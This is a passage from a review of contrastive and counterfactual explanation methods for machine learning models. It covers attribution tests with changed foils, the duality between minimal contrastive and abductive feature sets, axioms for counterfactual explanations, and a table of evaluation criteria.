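Conti and colleagues found the same problem in a model that translates English speech into French and has to choose between masculine and feminine words for the speaker. Attributions based on the difference score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary attributions, compared with 0.33 for those based on the relative score.

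They adapted the deletion test to check which score was right. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the recording and measured how often the model still produced either of the two words, and how often it switched from fact to foil when it did. With the difference score, the model produced either word in fewer than 20% of cases after they removed 2% of the recording. With the relative score, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after they removed 20%.

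Removing the top 5% by relative score switched over 70% of the remaining feminine words to masculine ones, but switched only about 30% of masculine words. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use masculine forms by default. In that case, the model produces a masculine word because feminine cues are absent, which a pertinent negative could reveal but a deletion could not.

Comparing attributions with evidence that people have marked is a worse test of whether they are contrastive than changing the foil. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the words that showed someone's occupation in short biographies. People marked about four words when the question named a foil and eight when it did not. Yet contrastive and ordinary attributions agreed about equally well with both sets of markings, so agreement with people could not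 show which attributions were contrastive. The two kinds of attribution were nearly identical when there were only two classes, as one would expect with only one possible foil.

An attribution that stays the same when the foil changes is not necessarily wrong, because a model may use the same evidence against several foils. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by planting words in the training data that distinguished particular classes, then checking that their method found them. The choice of foils matters too. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026), which examines explanations for the image-and-text model CLIP, finds that testing against the worst foil provides information that an average over foils does not.

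Sometimes there is no suitable foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looks for a single alternative word or word part that would have corrected a language model's failed answer. Its strict rule for choosing one excluded 67% of failures on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 38% on a mathematics benchmark. Coverage is therefore as important for contrastive attributions as for counterfactuals.

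### Minimal sets and their duals

In formal logic, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be altered to change the prediction, and it doesn't specify their new values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) pairs contrastive explanations with abductive ones, which are minimal sets of current feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

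One of their examples predicts whether someone will read an online post. The person skips it if it is long, or if it is a follow-up by an unknown author, and otherwise reads it. For a short post by a known author that starts a new thread, the rule predicts "reads" and gives these sets:

- abductive: {short, new thread} and {short, known author};
- contrastive: {length} and {thread, author}.

The prediction changes if the post becomes long, or if it becomes a follow-up by an unknown author. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each contrastive set is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones: it shares at least one feature with every abductive set, and would not if any of its features were removed. The reverse also holds, so a program that has found all the sets of one kind can compute all the sets of the other kind.

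This duality can also expose mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation for this post. If it were the only one, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. But the person would still read a short follow-up by a known author.

For the loan applicant, the contrastive sets are {income}, {debt} and {years in job}, because a large enough change to any one of them would secure the loan. The only abductive set contains all three features. Sparsity applies to these sets, but proximity does not because they contain no new values. Across six datasets, contrastive sets averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features.

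The duality holds only for the question "why not anything else?". If the bank also offered smaller loans, answering "why not a full loan?" would need a separate search. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest letting every feature vary, requiring the output to be the foil (here, the full loan), and restoring the original values one at a time as long as the foil remains possible.

A logical explanation can also compare two real cases. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest description of the similarities and differences between two cases that guarantees both outcomes. If an applicant with two years in the job was refused a loan, and a neighbour with the same income and debt but five years in the job got one, the explanation would give the shared income and debt and the difference in years. A tester would have to check both outcomes, but not whether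 the applicants are plausible, since both are real.

### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

The set {debt} does not tell the applicant what to do, and changing the debt to 20,000 pounds would not help. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) object in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that such sets are of no use to a person unless every feature has only two values, because otherwise they guarantee only that some change would work. That is too strong, because someone who learned that {country of birth} was a contrastive set would have grounds for a complaint without knowing which countries the bank favours.

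Amgoud and Cooper propose nine axioms that a method might satisfy. Six of them are enough to show the main conflicts:

- success: every input gets at least one explanation;
- feasibility: the explanation consists of values from the actual input;
- sceptical validity: every possible change to all of those values, with the rest fixed, alters the decision;
- novelty: the explanation contains only new values;
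- strong validity: every input with those new values gets a different decision;
- weak validity: putting the new values into the actual input alters the decision.

The other three rule out empty explanations, require the same explanations for all inputs with the same decision, and limit explanations to values that all those inputs share.

A debt of 1,250 pounds satisfies weak validity but not strong validity, because the bank would still refuse an otherwise identical applicant who earned 28,000 pounds.

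Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of axioms for every model and input. One combination is success, feasibility and sceptical validity. In their example, a program suggests the beach on hot days, the mountains to climbers on mild days and to skiers on freezing days, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema to someone who likes reading. It still suggests the cinema if the weather changes to mild, the hobby changes to climbing, or the two change to mild and skiing. So no part of the input guarantees a different suggestion whenever it changes, and a method that requires this guarantee must return nothing. Success, novelty and strong validity are also incompatible.

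The axioms separate five types of explanation, two about a whole class and three about a single input. Amgoud and Cooper place nearly all existing counterfactual methods in the least demanding type, which requires only novelty and weak validity. They include Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, but only its pertinent negatives fit this type, since a pertinent positive has to preserve the decision. They treat proximity, plausibility and actionability as further criteria for choosing among explanations of a given type, and warn that requiring actionability may leave some people without any explanation.

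### Which criteria apply to which form

Contrastive explanations in words can also be tested directly. When a language model's stated reason for rejecting an option is a missing fact, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) adds that fact to the option's description and queries the model again. As a control, it adds an unrelated sentence of about the same length. This resembles a validity test, but the tester has to make the change that the explanation only implies.

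| Form | Main test of accuracy | Proximity | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertinent negative | the addition changes the decision | yes | if someone wants the other outcome |
| Pertinent positive | the part alone preserves the decision | no, only size | no |
| Contrastive attribution | deleting top features produces the foil, and the scores follow changes in the relevant evidence | no | no |
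| Minimal contrastive set | some change to the set alters the output, and no smaller part of it could | no, only size | partly, as it gives no target values |
| Comparison of two cases | the stated facts guarantee both outcomes | no changed input | only as advice |
| Stated missing fact | adding the fact changes the choice | no distance to minimise | only as advice |

The review by Velmurugan and colleagues left out purely counterfactual or contrastive methods because of their specific requirements. That reason is weak for contrastive attributions, which are lists of numbers like any other attributions, so testers can apply deletion, stability and randomisation tests to them and add a test with a different foil. It is also weak for pertinent positives and minimal contrastive sets, because the review's guidelines already cover sets of features.

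The reason applies more strongly to pertinent negatives, which share most of their requirements with counterfactuals. A review with no room for proximity and plausibility could reasonably leave out every explanation that presents a changed input. That rule would exclude pertinent negatives but keep contrastive attributions, so whether an explanation is contrastive is the wrong criterion for exclusion.
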